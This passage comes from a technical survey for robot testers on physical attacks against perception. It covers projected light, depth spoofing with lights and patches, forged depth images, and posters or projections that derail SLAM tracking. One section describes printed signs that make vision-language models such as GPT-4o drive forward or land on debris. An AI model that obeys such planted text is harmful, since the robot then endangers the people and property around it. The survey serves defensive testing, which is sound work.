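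chance of hiding a sign = f(1) × f(2) × … × f(m)

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

If an approach is divided into five stretches, an attack that hides a sign 80% of the time in each stretch succeeds on 33% of approaches, while an attack that makes the detector report a nonexistent sign 20% of the time in each stretch succeeds on 67%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to one of the hiding attacks, its success rate fell from an average of 57% per picture to 6.6% per approach, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

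The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but they rarely are, since a patch that fails at 20 metres will often fail at 18 too. Memory also can't explain which car the attacks fooled, because the only car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the car fooled by two attacks had this memory. Poor transfer from the research detectors to the cars' own software probably matters more.

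The formulas are still useful for a warehouse robot, which approaches a shelf slowly and takes many pictures on the way. If its software keeps every detection, a single clear picture can defeat a patch meant to hide a box, but the software can also store a box that doesn't exist because of one bad picture. A tester should find out how long the software keeps a detection and whether later pictures can cancel it.

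### Projected and reflected light

An attacker can use light to display an image of a whole object or to alter the appearance of a real one. Displaying an object requires no knowledge of the model, because a detector is working as designed when it recognises a picture of a person. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks in which electronic displays show fake pedestrians or speed limits to make a car brake or drive too fast. In another attack, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the recognition software read it as 80. A shadow can have a similar effect.

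A projected pattern has a weakness that a printed one doesn't, because a projector can only add light. The brightness that the camera records is roughly proportional to

r × (a + p)

where r is the share of light that the surface reflects, a is the ordinary light falling on it and p is the light from the projector. In a warehouse lit at 500 lux, a projector that adds another 500 lux doubles the brightness of the areas it hits. In sunlight of 25,000 lux, the lowest level in the traffic-sign tests, it adds only 2%. A dark surface also changes much less than a pale one. Xie and colleagues point out that projectors need a flat surface nearby as well, which makes them impractical against drones outdoors. A warehouse full of pale cardboard under modest lighting is a far better place for this attack, though a depth camera may reveal that a projected box is flat.

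The robot's own lamp can also trigger an attack. Gupta and Passerone describe patches of retroreflective material, which sends light straight back to its source, placed on a sign. The patches are hard to notice by day, but at night they reflect a car's headlights and cause the car to misread the sign. If a robot carries a lamp next to its camera, a tester should examine suspicious objects with the lamp on.

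### Printed words that a model takes as instructions

Some robots decide what to do next using a large vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. Such a model can read signs and may follow the text on them as if it were a command. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", searched for signs that exploit this. A second language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which had worked. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour on several pictures at once. The method used only the target model's answers and the standing instructions that the robot gives it, without access to the model's internals.

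For a physical test, the researchers parked one small robotic car in front of another and photographed the scene with the second car's camera. The right answer was to stop. The percentages here are shares of the models' answers to these photographs, not collision rates. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4% of tests. A printed sign telling the car to go ahead raised this to 88% when it was on the parked car and 93% when it stood to the side. InternVL2.5, a model that anyone can download, chose to proceed in 17% of tests without a sign, and the same two sign positions raised this to 54% and 42%, increases of about 37 and 25 percentage points.

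In one test, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the car could hit something, but then gave the sign as a reason to think that going forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop simulation in which a drone had to choose which of two roofs to land on. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear one. When the roof covered in debris had a sign labeling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

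A sign with an instruction to proceed while people were crossing the road had no effect on GPT-4o, but the same word in different colours worked. The words mattered more than the colours. On pictures of rooftops, poorly chosen words in the best colours succeeded 6% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 26%, and well-chosen words in the best colours 73%. Designing a sign for several pictures helped it work on new ones, much as expectation over transformation helps a patch. Signs made for a single picture succeeded 84% of the time on that picture and 48% on new ones, while signs made for several pictures succeeded 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% on new ones.

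A sign can also mislead a robot without containing an instruction. In simulated street scenes, a drone looking for a particular town's police car picked an ordinary car with a false police label in about 92% of pictures. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a false label on a box, which costs almost nothing to make.

An ordinary patch succeeded much less often on the rooftop pictures. It worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is inexact because Burbano and colleagues tested the patch on a different model, LLaVA. They attribute GPT-4o's higher rates with signs partly to its ability to read text. If they are right, a newer model that reads better could be easier to mislead, so each model used in a robot needs its own test.

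Checking who issued an instruction would block some of these attacks. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable only with a fixed set of trusted people, which rules out a public street but not most warehouses. A warehouse robot could take orders only from the dispatch system and treat all printed words as information about objects. It would still have to verify a box's label, for example against the stock record.

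### Conditions that make attacks fail

Printed patches became less effective as the light increased in tests for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). The researchers photographed 30 patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and under five levels of light. The sunshine in the traffic-sign test may therefore have helped the cars, and a warehouse test should include the dimmest aisle.

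A steep viewing angle also helps the robot, because it makes the patch look narrower and distorts its pattern. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), some patches kept part of their effect at extreme angles, and results varied erratically with distance. A patch that fails at 3 and 9 metres may still work at 6, so a tester should film the whole approach instead of sampling a few positions.

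A patch that depends on its surroundings can fail if it is poorly aligned. On screen, Woo and Lee's most effective patches were strips placed around a car, which cut the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. Roof patches worked better in printed tests from about 40 metres up, which Woo and Lee take from a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. They left 20% to 34% of the detector's normal confidence, while strips on the ground left 43% and 75%. A roof patch moves with the car, but strips on the ground have to line up with it. Woo and Lee also cite work in which the same patch performed very differently from one camera to another, so a robot needs retesting when its camera changes.

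A failed attack is evidence of a robot's robustness only if the patch itself works. A tester should therefore first show that the same print fools the model it was designed on, through a similar camera and from the same distance. Wang and colleagues made this kind of check before testing their stickers against the cars, so their 28 failures are evidence of the cars' robustness.

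## False depth from stereo and RGB-D cameras

A robot that recognises a box correctly can still misjudge its distance, and then stop too early, drive into the box or close its gripper on empty air. An attacker can make a stereo camera produce a false distance by getting its software to match two different points as if they were the same one.

### How two images give a distance

Take a point Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera's axis. In the left image it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The right camera sits B metres further to the right, so in its image the point appears at f(X − B)/Z. The difference between the two positions is the shift d, also called the disparity:

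d = fX/Z − f(X − B)/Z = fB/Z, and so Z = fB/d

With f = 640 pixels and B = 0.05 metres, a shift of 16 pixels means a distance of 2 metres. If the software picks a false match with a shift of 64 pixels, it reports an obstacle at 0.5 metres.

The depth error caused by a small matching error grows roughly with the square of the distance. With this camera, a 2-pixel error moves a point at 2 metres to 1.8 or 2.3 metres, and one at 4 metres to 3.2 or 5.3 metres. At half a metre, the same error moves a point by only about 1.5 centimetres, though that may still exceed a gripper's clearance.

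### Where false matches come from

To find the shift, the software compares a small area of the left image with areas along the same row of the right image and picks the best match. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write the mismatch at pixel x and shift d as C(x, d). On a texture that repeats every s pixels,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

so several shifts fit about equally well. Suppose a wire-mesh panel 2 metres from the camera repeats every 2.5 centimetres, or 8 pixels. The true shift is 16 pixels, but 8 and 24 fit almost as well, and they mean 4 metres and 1.3 metres. Software usually settles such ties by assuming that neighbouring points lie at similar distances, which doesn't help if the whole panel repeats.

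Glare causes false matches because a bright light can look much stronger in one image than in the other. Lens flare occurs when some of a lamp's light bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens and forms a faint coloured spot on the opposite side of the image centre from the lamp. If both images contain such a spot, the software may match the two and calculate a distance to an object that isn't there.

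Damage to one lens of a stereo camera can be enough to create false depth. He et al. put scratched glass over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera and left the other clean. The scratches produce streaks when bright light hits them. Where the streak fell, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away.

### DoubleStar: false obstacles made with two lights

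*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used two light sources to make stereo cameras detect obstacles in empty air. The attack required no access to the cameras' software or images.

Their first mechanism, the beams attack, uses the glare itself. Each light points mainly at one lens, so a different light looks brightest in each image, and the software matches the two bright spots as if they were one object. If the beams cross, the distance D between the lights adds to the distance between the lenses, and the shift grows from fB/z to f(B + D)/z, where z is the real distance to the lights. The false distance is therefore

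z × B/(B + D)

With lenses 12 centimetres apart and lights 1 metre apart and 4 metres away, the false obstacle appears at 0.43 metres.

The second mechanism, the orbs attack, uses the flare spots. The spots lie opposite the lights in each image, so in this attack uncrossed beams produce the near obstacle, at z × B/(D − B), or 0.55 metres in the same example. In a third arrangement, both beams cover both lenses.

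Zhou and colleagues tested two stereo cameras made for robots, the ZED and the RealSense D415, and a drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. They counted false obstacles on the drone only if they appeared closer than 6 metres, where its obstacle avoidance starts to act. They report no maximum range for the D415 and give only one example, in which lights 10 metres away created a false obstacle at about 0.5 metres.

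| Device | Longest distance from the lights, night | Longest distance from the lights, day |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 | 13 m (15 m for false obstacles beyond 6 m) | 7 to 8 m |
| ZED | Not tested | 11 m |

These figures are maximum distances. Zhou and colleagues tried each arrangement three times and recorded which false distances appeared but not how often, so there are no success rates. The drone reported false distances from 0.5 to 16 metres, and the attacker had only loose control over them. With both beams covering both lenses from 4 metres away at night, the reading could fall anywhere in that range. With uncrossed beams from 4 to 8 metres away, the formula predicted an obstacle about 1 metre away, but the drone reported one more than 10 metres away. Crossed beams at night produced distances close to the predictions. An attacker could probably stop a robot this way, but would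 find it hard to place a false surface precisely enough to misdirect a gripper.

The attack also worked in flight. From 7 metres away, the lights stopped the drone while its pilot was still pushing the control forward. When the drone was following a person, two hand-held torches made it drift off course, and moving the false obstacle from side to side made it shake. At a flying speed of 1 metre per second, the attack worked in snow, rain and a 20-mile-per-hour wind. Fast or high flight made aiming harder, and ambient light above 4,000 lux could make the attack fail, because the camera shortened its exposure and the background became clearer. A warehouse at 500 lux is much dimmer, so an indoor robot may be easier to attack than the drone was by day.

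At night, the attack sometimes worked using only flare from lights outside the picture. The drone's cameras cover 30 degrees to either side, but from 3 to 6 metres the attack worked at about 45 degrees. A lens hood can block this stray light, but not light from sources within the picture. Polarising filters didn't stop the beams or the flare. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking for saturated pixels, which would at least identify the part of the depth image that the robot shouldn't rely on.

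The D415 can also project an infrared pattern to help with matching. Zhou and colleagues ran the attack with the pattern off and then on, indoors and outdoors, and the false obstacle appeared every time. They suspect their lights washed out the pattern.

### Depth cameras that send out light

A structured-light camera replaces one of a stereo camera's two lenses with a projector, which casts a known pattern, usually in infrared. The camera calculates distance from the shift of each part of the pattern, using the same formula as a stereo camera. *Kinect Range Sensing* (Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb, 2015) describes the first Microsoft Kinect, which has its projector 7.5 centimetres from its infrared camera. The Kinect compares areas of 9 by 9 pixels with a stored copy of the pattern.

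A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to reach a surface and return. Many models send out light that brightens and dims m times a second and measure the delay φ in its cycle, in radians:

Z = cφ/(4πm)

where c is the speed of light. At 30 million cycles a second, a delay of a quarter of a cycle means 1.25 metres. The delay reaches a full cycle at 5 metres, so a surface at 6 metres gives the same reading as one at 1 metre. The second Kinect uses three frequencies to extend its range.

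Other devices send a short pulse and calculate the distance Z = ct/2 from the time t the echo takes to return. An error of one billionth of a second in t changes the calculated distance by 15 centimetres. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that LiDAR based on this principle is open to attack because the receiver can't distinguish a real echo from other light that arrives while it is measuring. An attacker can flood the receiver with pulses so that it can't pick out the real echo.

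| Camera | What disturbs it | What to try in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo | Repeated or blank surfaces, glare, damage to one lens | Wire mesh, a bare wall, a lamp in view |
| Structured light | Sunlight, another camera's pattern, areas the projector can't reach | An open loading door, two robots facing each other |
| Time of flight | Strong light, another device at the same frequency, edges where light returns from two distances, warming up | The same, plus a wall measured from a cold start |

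In one scene that Sarbolandi and colleagues measured, the structured-light Kinect had no depth for about 20% of the area because of hidden surfaces, compared with about 5% for the time-of-flight Kinect. Missing depth is safer than false depth if the robot treats the gap as unknown, but dangerous if the robot treats the gap as free space.

Sources disagree about how well depth cameras measure blank surfaces. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) counts these surfaces as a strength of both kinds of active camera, since neither depends on the surface's own texture. *ExStereo* (2026), which studies robot control, lists them with transparent and shiny objects as surfaces that conventional depth sensors measure poorly and stereo measures more reliably. But in examples from *FAST* (2026), two leading stereo networks failed on a transparent object, reporting the distance of the background behind it. *PromptStereo*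 (2026) found that one of the same networks also did poorly on reflective surfaces, and reports reasonable depth from its own network even on large mirrors. These errors occurred without any attack, so before trying a designed attack, a tester should measure the robot's depth errors on boxes wrapped in clear film and count them as its normal performance.

### Patches that mislead depth networks

Many newer stereo systems use neural networks to match the two images. A printed patch appears in both images, so the attacker can't change them separately. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), Liu, Kuang and colleagues first adjusted patches pixel by pixel against nine such networks. The patches worked on the network they were designed for but rarely on another. Testing each network's patches on the other eight gave 72 pairings. In 85% to 100% of these, depending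 on the stage of matching that the attack targeted, fewer than 10% of the patch's pixels got a wrong depth.

Researchers searched about 44,000 combinations of simple visual traits for patterns that cause depth errors. Most of the successful patterns had sharp edges, repeated blocks and many holes. The repetition creates several plausible matches, and the holes break the assumption that neighbouring points lie at similar distances. On new driving pictures, these patterns produced wrong depth on 62% to 90% of the patch when the search could use the target network's output. When the researchers tested the patterns on a different network, the depth was wrong on more than half the patch in 60% of the pairings. The patterns also misled three older matching programs that don't use neural networks.

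Liu and colleagues printed patches about a metre across and drove a ground vehicle with two cameras towards them.

| Distance | Patch area with wrong depth, searched pattern | Patch area with wrong depth, pixel-by-pixel design |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |

The searched pattern still affected more than half its area when turned 45 degrees, and about 40% in shade or direct noon sun. These figures count every pixel whose shift was wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%, whether the error made the surface look nearer or farther. With the example camera above, a 3-pixel error makes a surface 2 metres away appear to be at 1.7 or 2.5 metres. The figures therefore show that the patch spoils the depth image, but not whether the vehicle would brake unnecessarily or drive into the patch.

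*DepthVanish* tried to produce the second, more dangerous error by making a near surface look distant. For a simulated patch 7 metres away, repeating a texture changed the measured distance only to 7.1 metres, but adding gaps between the repeats in both directions raised it to 14.1 metres. Xing and colleagues then designed the texture and gaps together and printed the patch. It disturbed the depth image from a RealSense D435i camera, even when rotated, but they show this only in pictures, without error figures. The printed patches affected the neural networks less than the digital patches did, perhaps partly because the researchers took the left and right photographs one after the other with a phone.

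A network that estimates depth from a single image has no second view to check the estimate against. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light patterns onto an object and improved the patterns by testing each candidate on the real object. Parts of the object vanished from the estimated scene.

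He and colleagues measured how far their scratches shifted single-image depth estimates. In driving pictures, scratches designed for a particular network made cars seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches shifted the average estimate by less than 8%, so testing with ordinary wear would be a poor substitute for testing with the attack. When a real car approached a scratched camera, the estimate was wrong by about 4.7 metres by day and 7 metres at night. With the car's lights off at night, the average change was below 2%. The effect was strongest at about 20 metres, well beyond a robot arm's reach, so learning what it means for grasping would require repeating the test at close range.

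Retraining on attacked images gave only limited protection. After Liu and colleagues retrained three stereo networks, known patterns spoiled no more than about 5% of the patch, but a new search found patterns that spoiled about 30%. In a study by He and colleagues, new scratches designed for a retrained single-image network made cars appear 33.5% closer at night, compared with 32.4% before retraining.

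### Forged depth images

An attacker who can get into the software can supply false depth without misleading the camera, because a neural network can turn an ordinary photograph into a plausible depth image. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (Kawachi and Matsuura, 2026) studies this threat in a system that lets a device prove where it is. The device records colour and depth at a place, and later sends new measurements for comparison. The attacker has never been to the place but has public photographs of it.

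The device uses each feature's depth and the camera's focal length and image centre to calculate a point in space. The verifier then projects that point back into the image using its own copy of the camera's parameters. If the true focal length is 640 pixels but the attacker guesses 672, a feature 200 pixels from the image centre is projected to about 190 pixels from it, and the verifier detects the forgery from the difference.

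Kawachi and Matsuura trained a detector on 43 geometric measurements, including this one. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Against three depth networks, the detector scored 0.997 to 0.999 when the attacker had to estimate the parameters, but 0.54 to 0.61 when the attacker knew them exactly.

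Retraining helped at first only because the genuine software rounded feature positions to whole pixels and the forgeries didn't. Once the attacker copied the rounding, the retrained detector's score fell to 0.48. Training it again against this stronger attacker raised the score to 0.70 for one depth network and 0.82 for another. Kawachi and Matsuura didn't measure the third network.

The remaining error was mainly in shape. The detector rotates and shifts the points from the original recording to fit the new ones as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gaps. Forged depth tends to leave larger gaps. In a separate test, with all views within 20 centimetres and 12 degrees of the original, a detector trained on such views scored at least 0.98 even though the attacker knew the parameters. The detector failed again when the researchers forged depth using the true position of every feature,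 which a remote attacker wouldn't have.

The near-perfect first score is a poor guide to how well detection would work on robots. An attacker can learn a camera's parameters by calibrating the same model or reading published data. Also, if the camera sends a depth image and the robot's software calculates the points itself, as is common, the software doesn't use the attacker's guess at those parameters, so the strongest clue disappears. The shape comparison could still help a robot that returns to a place it has recorded. Protecting the whole path from the sensor to the software would prevent this kind of injection.

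### Checks for a tester

**Left-right consistency.** The software matches the left image to the right, then the right to the left, and compares the shifts. If d_L is the shift at pixel x of the left image, and d_R is the shift at the matching pixel of the right image, a common test is

|d_L(x) − d_R(x − d_L(x))| ≤ 1 pixel

Checking that matches agree in both directions between the two images removes many errors at the edges of objects, where only one camera has a clear view. The check may miss the DoubleStar attack, because the two false spots can match each other in both directions. A repeated texture can pass in the same way. The tester should also record how much better the best match was than the second best, since a near tie means the distance is doubtful.

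**Known distances.** The tester places a flat board at measured distances across the robot's working range, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and records the average error, the spread, the share of missing pixels and the share of pixels whose error exceeds the gripper's clearance at each distance. The tester then repeats the series with a lamp in view, with wire mesh or clear film over the board, and with a second robot running nearby. During normal work, the robot can check its depth readings against the floor, because the camera's height and tilt determine how far away each part of it should be. It can also check them against its own gripper, whose position can be calculated from the arm's joint angles.

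**Comparison over time.** If the robot drives half a metre towards a real surface, the measured distance should fall by half a metre. The false match on the wire mesh at 1.3 metres is two-thirds of the true distance, so it would fall by only 33 centimetres as long as the software kept choosing the same match. The false obstacle at 0.43 metres in the DoubleStar example would come only about 5 centimetres closer. The robot's movement must be measured from its wheels or arm joints, since a position calculated from the same corrupted images could contain a corresponding error. A skilled attacker could also make false depth follow the robot's movements, which is one reason to compare the depth with readings from an independent sensor such as LiDAR.

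## False motion: attacks on position tracking

A robot that tracks its position by camera relies on its surroundings staying still. If everything in view slides to the left, the software calculates that the camera has moved or turned to the right. An attacker can therefore make the software detect movement that never happened, using either a moving image, such as a projected video, or a still image whose details look so alike that the software mistakes one for another. The planning and control software may then drive the robot into a wall, even though it is working correctly, because the position it was given is wrong.

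### How matched points become a position

Most of the attacks described here target ORB-SLAM2 or its successor ORB-SLAM3, two freely available SLAM programs. Both work in five steps.

They first look for corners with a test called FAST, which compares a pixel with 16 others on a small circle around it. The pixel counts as a corner if at least nine in a row are all clearly brighter or all clearly darker than it. The software then describes the corner with a string of 256 bits, each recording which of two nearby points is brighter.

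The second step is matching. For each feature, the software searches the next picture for one with nearly the same bits, usually close to where the feature would appear if the camera kept moving the same way.

The third step turns the matches into a movement. Each matched feature belongs to a point whose position in the map the software has already worked out. For any guess at the camera's new position and direction, the software can calculate where that point should appear in the picture. The gap between this prediction and the feature's actual place is the reprojection error, and the software adjusts its guess to make the total as small as possible:

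minimise Σ ‖x_i − π(R X_i + t)‖² over R and t

Here X_i is the position of point i in the map and x_i is its pixel position in the image. The rotation R and shift t convert map positions into positions relative to the camera. The function π projects a point into the image by the same rule as in a stereo camera, so a point X metres to the right and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels right of the centre.

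With a focal length of f = 640 pixels, moving the camera 3.1 centimetres sideways shifts a point 4 metres away by 5 pixels in the image. If a pattern at that distance slides 5 pixels between frames, at 30 frames per second, the software can calculate that a parked robot is moving sideways at almost a metre per second. It might instead calculate a turn of about 13 degrees per second, because turning and moving sideways change the image of a flat surface in much the same way.

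The fourth step, bundle adjustment, adjusts recent camera positions and map points together to reduce the reprojection error further. The last step, loop closure, removes accumulated drift when the camera returns to a known place, though an attacker can fake such a return too. Both steps remove small random errors well. But if most points fit the same false motion, there is little reprojection error left to correct, and the false motion can enter the map.

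### When the false points are in the majority

There are always some wrong matches, so the software rejects outliers, which are matches that don't fit the movement of the rest. A common method, RANSAC (random sample consensus), picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera movement that would explain them, and counts how many other matches agree to within a pixel or two. After repeating this many times, it keeps the movement that the most matches agree with, discards the matches that disagree, and recalculates the movement from the rest.

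Suppose a robot is standing still and an attack makes 40 of its 100 tracked features appear to move 5 pixels in the same direction. Averaging all 100 features would give an error of 2 pixels. RANSAC keeps the largest group of features that agree on one motion, so it discards the 40 false ones and correctly estimates that the robot hasn't moved. If the attack shifts 60 features instead, RANSAC keeps those and discards the 40 correct ones. Its error is then the full 5 pixels, compared with 3 pixels for the average.

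The false features also have to be consistent with one another. If 60 features jump in 60 different directions, no false movement gets more than a few votes, and the tracker bases its estimate on the 40 still features.

A patch's effect on tracking depends on its share of the detected features rather than its share of the image. ORB-SLAM spreads its features across the image, which limits how many can fall on a small patch when the scene is full of detail. In a bare corridor, the patch may supply most of the features.

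### AoR: details that look alike

*Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called AoR, which hides many nearly identical details in an ordinary-looking advertising poster. The software selects these details because they make excellent corners, but then mistakes many of them for one another. A wire-mesh panel causes errors in a stereo camera for the same reason. The errors can be consistent with each other. For example, if the software matches every feature to its left-hand neighbour, they all appear to have moved by exactly the distance between neighbours.

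Changing the brightness of random pixels in driving pictures didn't have this effect. ORB-SLAM2 rarely selected the altered points as features, and its map stayed the same.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the program works internally, but does need the same camera and a recording of the place. A neural network uses the recording to adapt the poster to its surroundings. Posters made without this step had only a slight effect, and adapting them made the attack about 60% more effective on average.

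Chen and colleagues placed posters beside the route of a BMW X3 carrying an RGB-D camera, and later beside the route of a small wheeled robot indoors. They tried five SLAM programs in each case. They also pasted patches into public driving recordings. The errors below are root mean square errors, meaning the square root of the average squared distance between the calculated and true positions along the route.

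| Test | SLAM program | Error without the attack | Error with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving recordings with pasted patches | DynaSLAM | 3.25 m | 23.20 m |
| Car, warehouse | ORB-SLAM3 | 11.51 m | 20.19 m |
| Car, parking garage | ORB-SLAM3 | 7.55 m | 13.09 m |
| Wheeled robot, corridor | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.52 m | 7.02 m |
| Wheeled robot, office | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.37 m | 3.26 m |

The paper's headline figure, an error of up to 713%, comes from edited recordings. It matches the first row, where the error with patches is 7.1 times the error without them, an increase of 614%. In the car's five main test locations, the programs lost track altogether in three of the 25 combinations of program and place. In the other combinations, the attack raised the error to at most 2.4 times its normal value. Indoors, the programs lost track in three of 25 combinations, and in the others the error was 1.3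 to 4.6 times its normal value.

The systems' errors without any attack are a bigger problem for anyone applying these results. The car's system was off by 11.5 metres on routes only 20 to 80 metres long, which makes it useless for steering even when nobody is attacking it. The wheeled robot's normal error of about 1.5 metres would be enough to make it hit a rack in most warehouse aisles. A better-tuned system might resist the posters better, or its error might grow by a larger factor because it starts out smaller.

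The most convincing test was in closed loop. The robot had to drive 8.5 metres along a corridor 2 metres wide, and without an attack it went straight to its destination. When the researchers put a patch 30 centimetres square on a rubbish bin, ORB-SLAM3 calculated that the corridor curved, and the robot turned into the wall. The paper describes one such collision and doesn't give a success rate.

On the road, posters about 50 centimetres square had much less effect than posters of 75 or 100 centimetres, even when several small ones covered as much area as one larger one. Posters at the side of the road worked better than those straight ahead, because features at the side move faster across the picture. In a warehouse, the ends of racks and the sides of pallets are therefore better places to test than the far wall.

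Chen and colleagues also built a defence. It converts each picture into a map of texture, in which dense, fine detail stands out, and a neural network flags textures that differ from those of ordinary scenes. After an alarm, the software changes how it adds up reprojection errors. Instead of its squared error E, each feature contributes

c² × ln(1 + E/c²)

where c is smaller for features that the software trusts less. A feature that is 5 pixels off normally adds 25 to the total. With c = 1 it adds only 3.3, and with c = 0.5 only 1.2, so it has much less influence on the calculated movement. The aim is to rely less on tightly packed features and more on those in sparser areas.

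The defence detected 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in 62 scenes without an attack. With so few scenes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. The SLAM programs no longer lost track, and most errors fell, but ORB-SLAM3's error in the corridor fell only from 7.64 to 4.77 metres, still about three times its normal value. Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker could design posters to avoid detection, but they didn't test any. The 62 scenes came from roads, where long rows of identical cartons and barcodes are rare, so a warehouse operator would have to measure false alarms on site.

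### Invisible lights in a car park

An attacker can cause the same confusion with infrared lights, which people can't see. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, put 74 small ones around an indoor car park and drove a self-driving Lincoln through it at up to 5 miles per hour. The lights were much brighter than their surroundings in the camera images, so ORB-SLAM2 selected them as features. They were also identical, so it mixed them up.

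Without the attack, the calculated route closely followed the real one. When the lights blinked, the calculated route broke into pieces, and at one point the car appeared to be driving into the sky. Wang and colleagues show this only on a map and don't give the error in metres. They count six places within about 0.27 miles where a driver would have had to take over.

The attack is better suited to indoor robots, because outdoors sunlight interferes with weak infrared lights and satellite positioning can correct the route. But installing dozens of lights unnoticed would be hard. An infrared filter on the camera stops the attack completely, but Wang and colleagues argue that it would also worsen a car's view at night. They propose software that looks for each light's reflection on the road, which reflects visible red light but absorbs most infrared. The software scored an AUC of 0.82, where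 0.5 is guessing. Car paint and some bright surfaces reflect infrared, which can cause errors in this check, and shiny film or a painted floor might do the same in a warehouse. A robot that already carries lamps for dark aisles has little reason to omit the filter from its RGB camera.

### Phantom Path: a picture that moves

An attacker can't easily steer the errors that AoR produces. *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Phantom Path, which controls the direction of the error by projecting a video of a pattern that slides steadily one way. All the features on the screen move together, so outlier rejection can accept their motion as the majority.

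The researchers pointed a fixed camera at the screen for 30 seconds and recorded how far ORB-SLAM3 calculated the camera had travelled. They did this first in simulation and then with a real projector and a RealSense D435i camera. They tested a checkerboard, an irregular noise pattern and an artistic design. The checkerboard hardly worked. Where four squares meet, the circle in the FAST test splits into four short arcs, so it never contains nine bright or dark pixels in a row, and ORB-SLAM3 usually couldn't start.

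| Distance to screen | Share of view, simulation | Reported shift, simulation: noise | Reported shift, simulation: artistic | Reported shift, real camera: both patterns, noon and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | All | 125 m | 39 m (lost track) | 228–252 m |
| 0.9 m | 81% | 115 m | 115 m | 204–222 m |
| 1.0 m | 66% | 97 m | 105 m | 195–213 m |
| 1.1 m | 54% | 81 m | 88 m | 172–187 m |
| 1.2 m | 46% | 13 m (lost track) | 93 m | 155–172 m |
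| 1.3 m | 39% | 18 m (lost track) | 13 m (lost track) | 124–156 m |

In simulation, the shift caused by the noise pattern dropped sharply when the screen filled less than about half the view. Ebine and colleagues conclude that the attack may weaken below that point, which would fit the majority rule. But every small shift in the table for these two patterns occurred when the program lost tracking. A program that stops calculating its position can't drift further, so a shift of 13 metres doesn't mean it tracked the still background correctly. The artistic pattern also caused a shift of 93 metres while filling only 46% of the view.

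The real camera showed no sharp drop. Ebine and colleagues say its shifts were larger because it captured more of the screen than the simulated camera did. A tester should therefore measure how much of the view the screen fills in the robot's own pictures, and shouldn't treat half as a safe limit.

The metres in the table need a separate check, because a single camera can't measure absolute size. If the scene and the camera's movement were both ten times as large, the pictures would be the same, because every fX/Z would be unchanged. In single-camera mode, ORB-SLAM3 sets the scale of its map arbitrarily at the start, so one of its "metres" can be any length. The D435i also measures depth, which would give real metres, but Ebine and colleagues don't say whether ORB-SLAM3 used the depth data.

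The figures suggest that the test used single-camera tracking. With depth measurements, the software would work out how fast the pattern moved across the screen, and the shift would be the same at every distance. Without them, it can measure only movement in pixels, which shrinks in proportion as the screen gets further away. For the noise pattern and the real camera, the shift multiplied by the distance stays between 182 and 200 at all six distances, at noon and at night. For a shift of 252 metres in 30 seconds to be real, the pattern would also have to move across a screen 80 centimetres away at 8.4 metres per second. The test is good evidence that a still camera can appear to travel steadily, but the 252 metres are probably not a real distance.

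Ebine and colleagues then simulated the whole control loop. A drone followed a straight route 3 metres above a warehouse floor towards a screen 60 metres from its start. The pattern on the screen moved downwards, so ORB-SLAM3 calculated that the drone was rising, and the control software made it descend. With a screen 9 metres high and 12 metres wide, the drone ended up about 70 metres below its starting position. The simulator recorded the drone's true position, so the scale of this figure is reliable, but a real drone would have hit the floor after descending 3 metres. Screens of 6 by 8 metres and 3 by 4 metres caused smaller deviations.

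Few attackers could put up a screen of that size unnoticed. A slow ground robot is an easier target because it passes close to walls. If its camera has a focal length of 640 pixels and takes images of 640 by 480 pixels, a surface 2 metres away has to cover 1.5 square metres to fill half the view. A passing forklift or a rising roller door can also fill half the view by accident, so a tester can use either for an easy first trial.

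Ebine and colleagues suggest adding a LiDAR or an IMU, or removing moving objects from the pictures before ORB-SLAM3 uses them. Removing moving objects has the same majority problem, because the software has to know the camera's own movement to tell which part of the picture is moving. It also won't protect against a still poster. DynaSLAM already filters out moving objects, and it had the largest relative error in the AoR tests.

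### Networks that estimate motion directly

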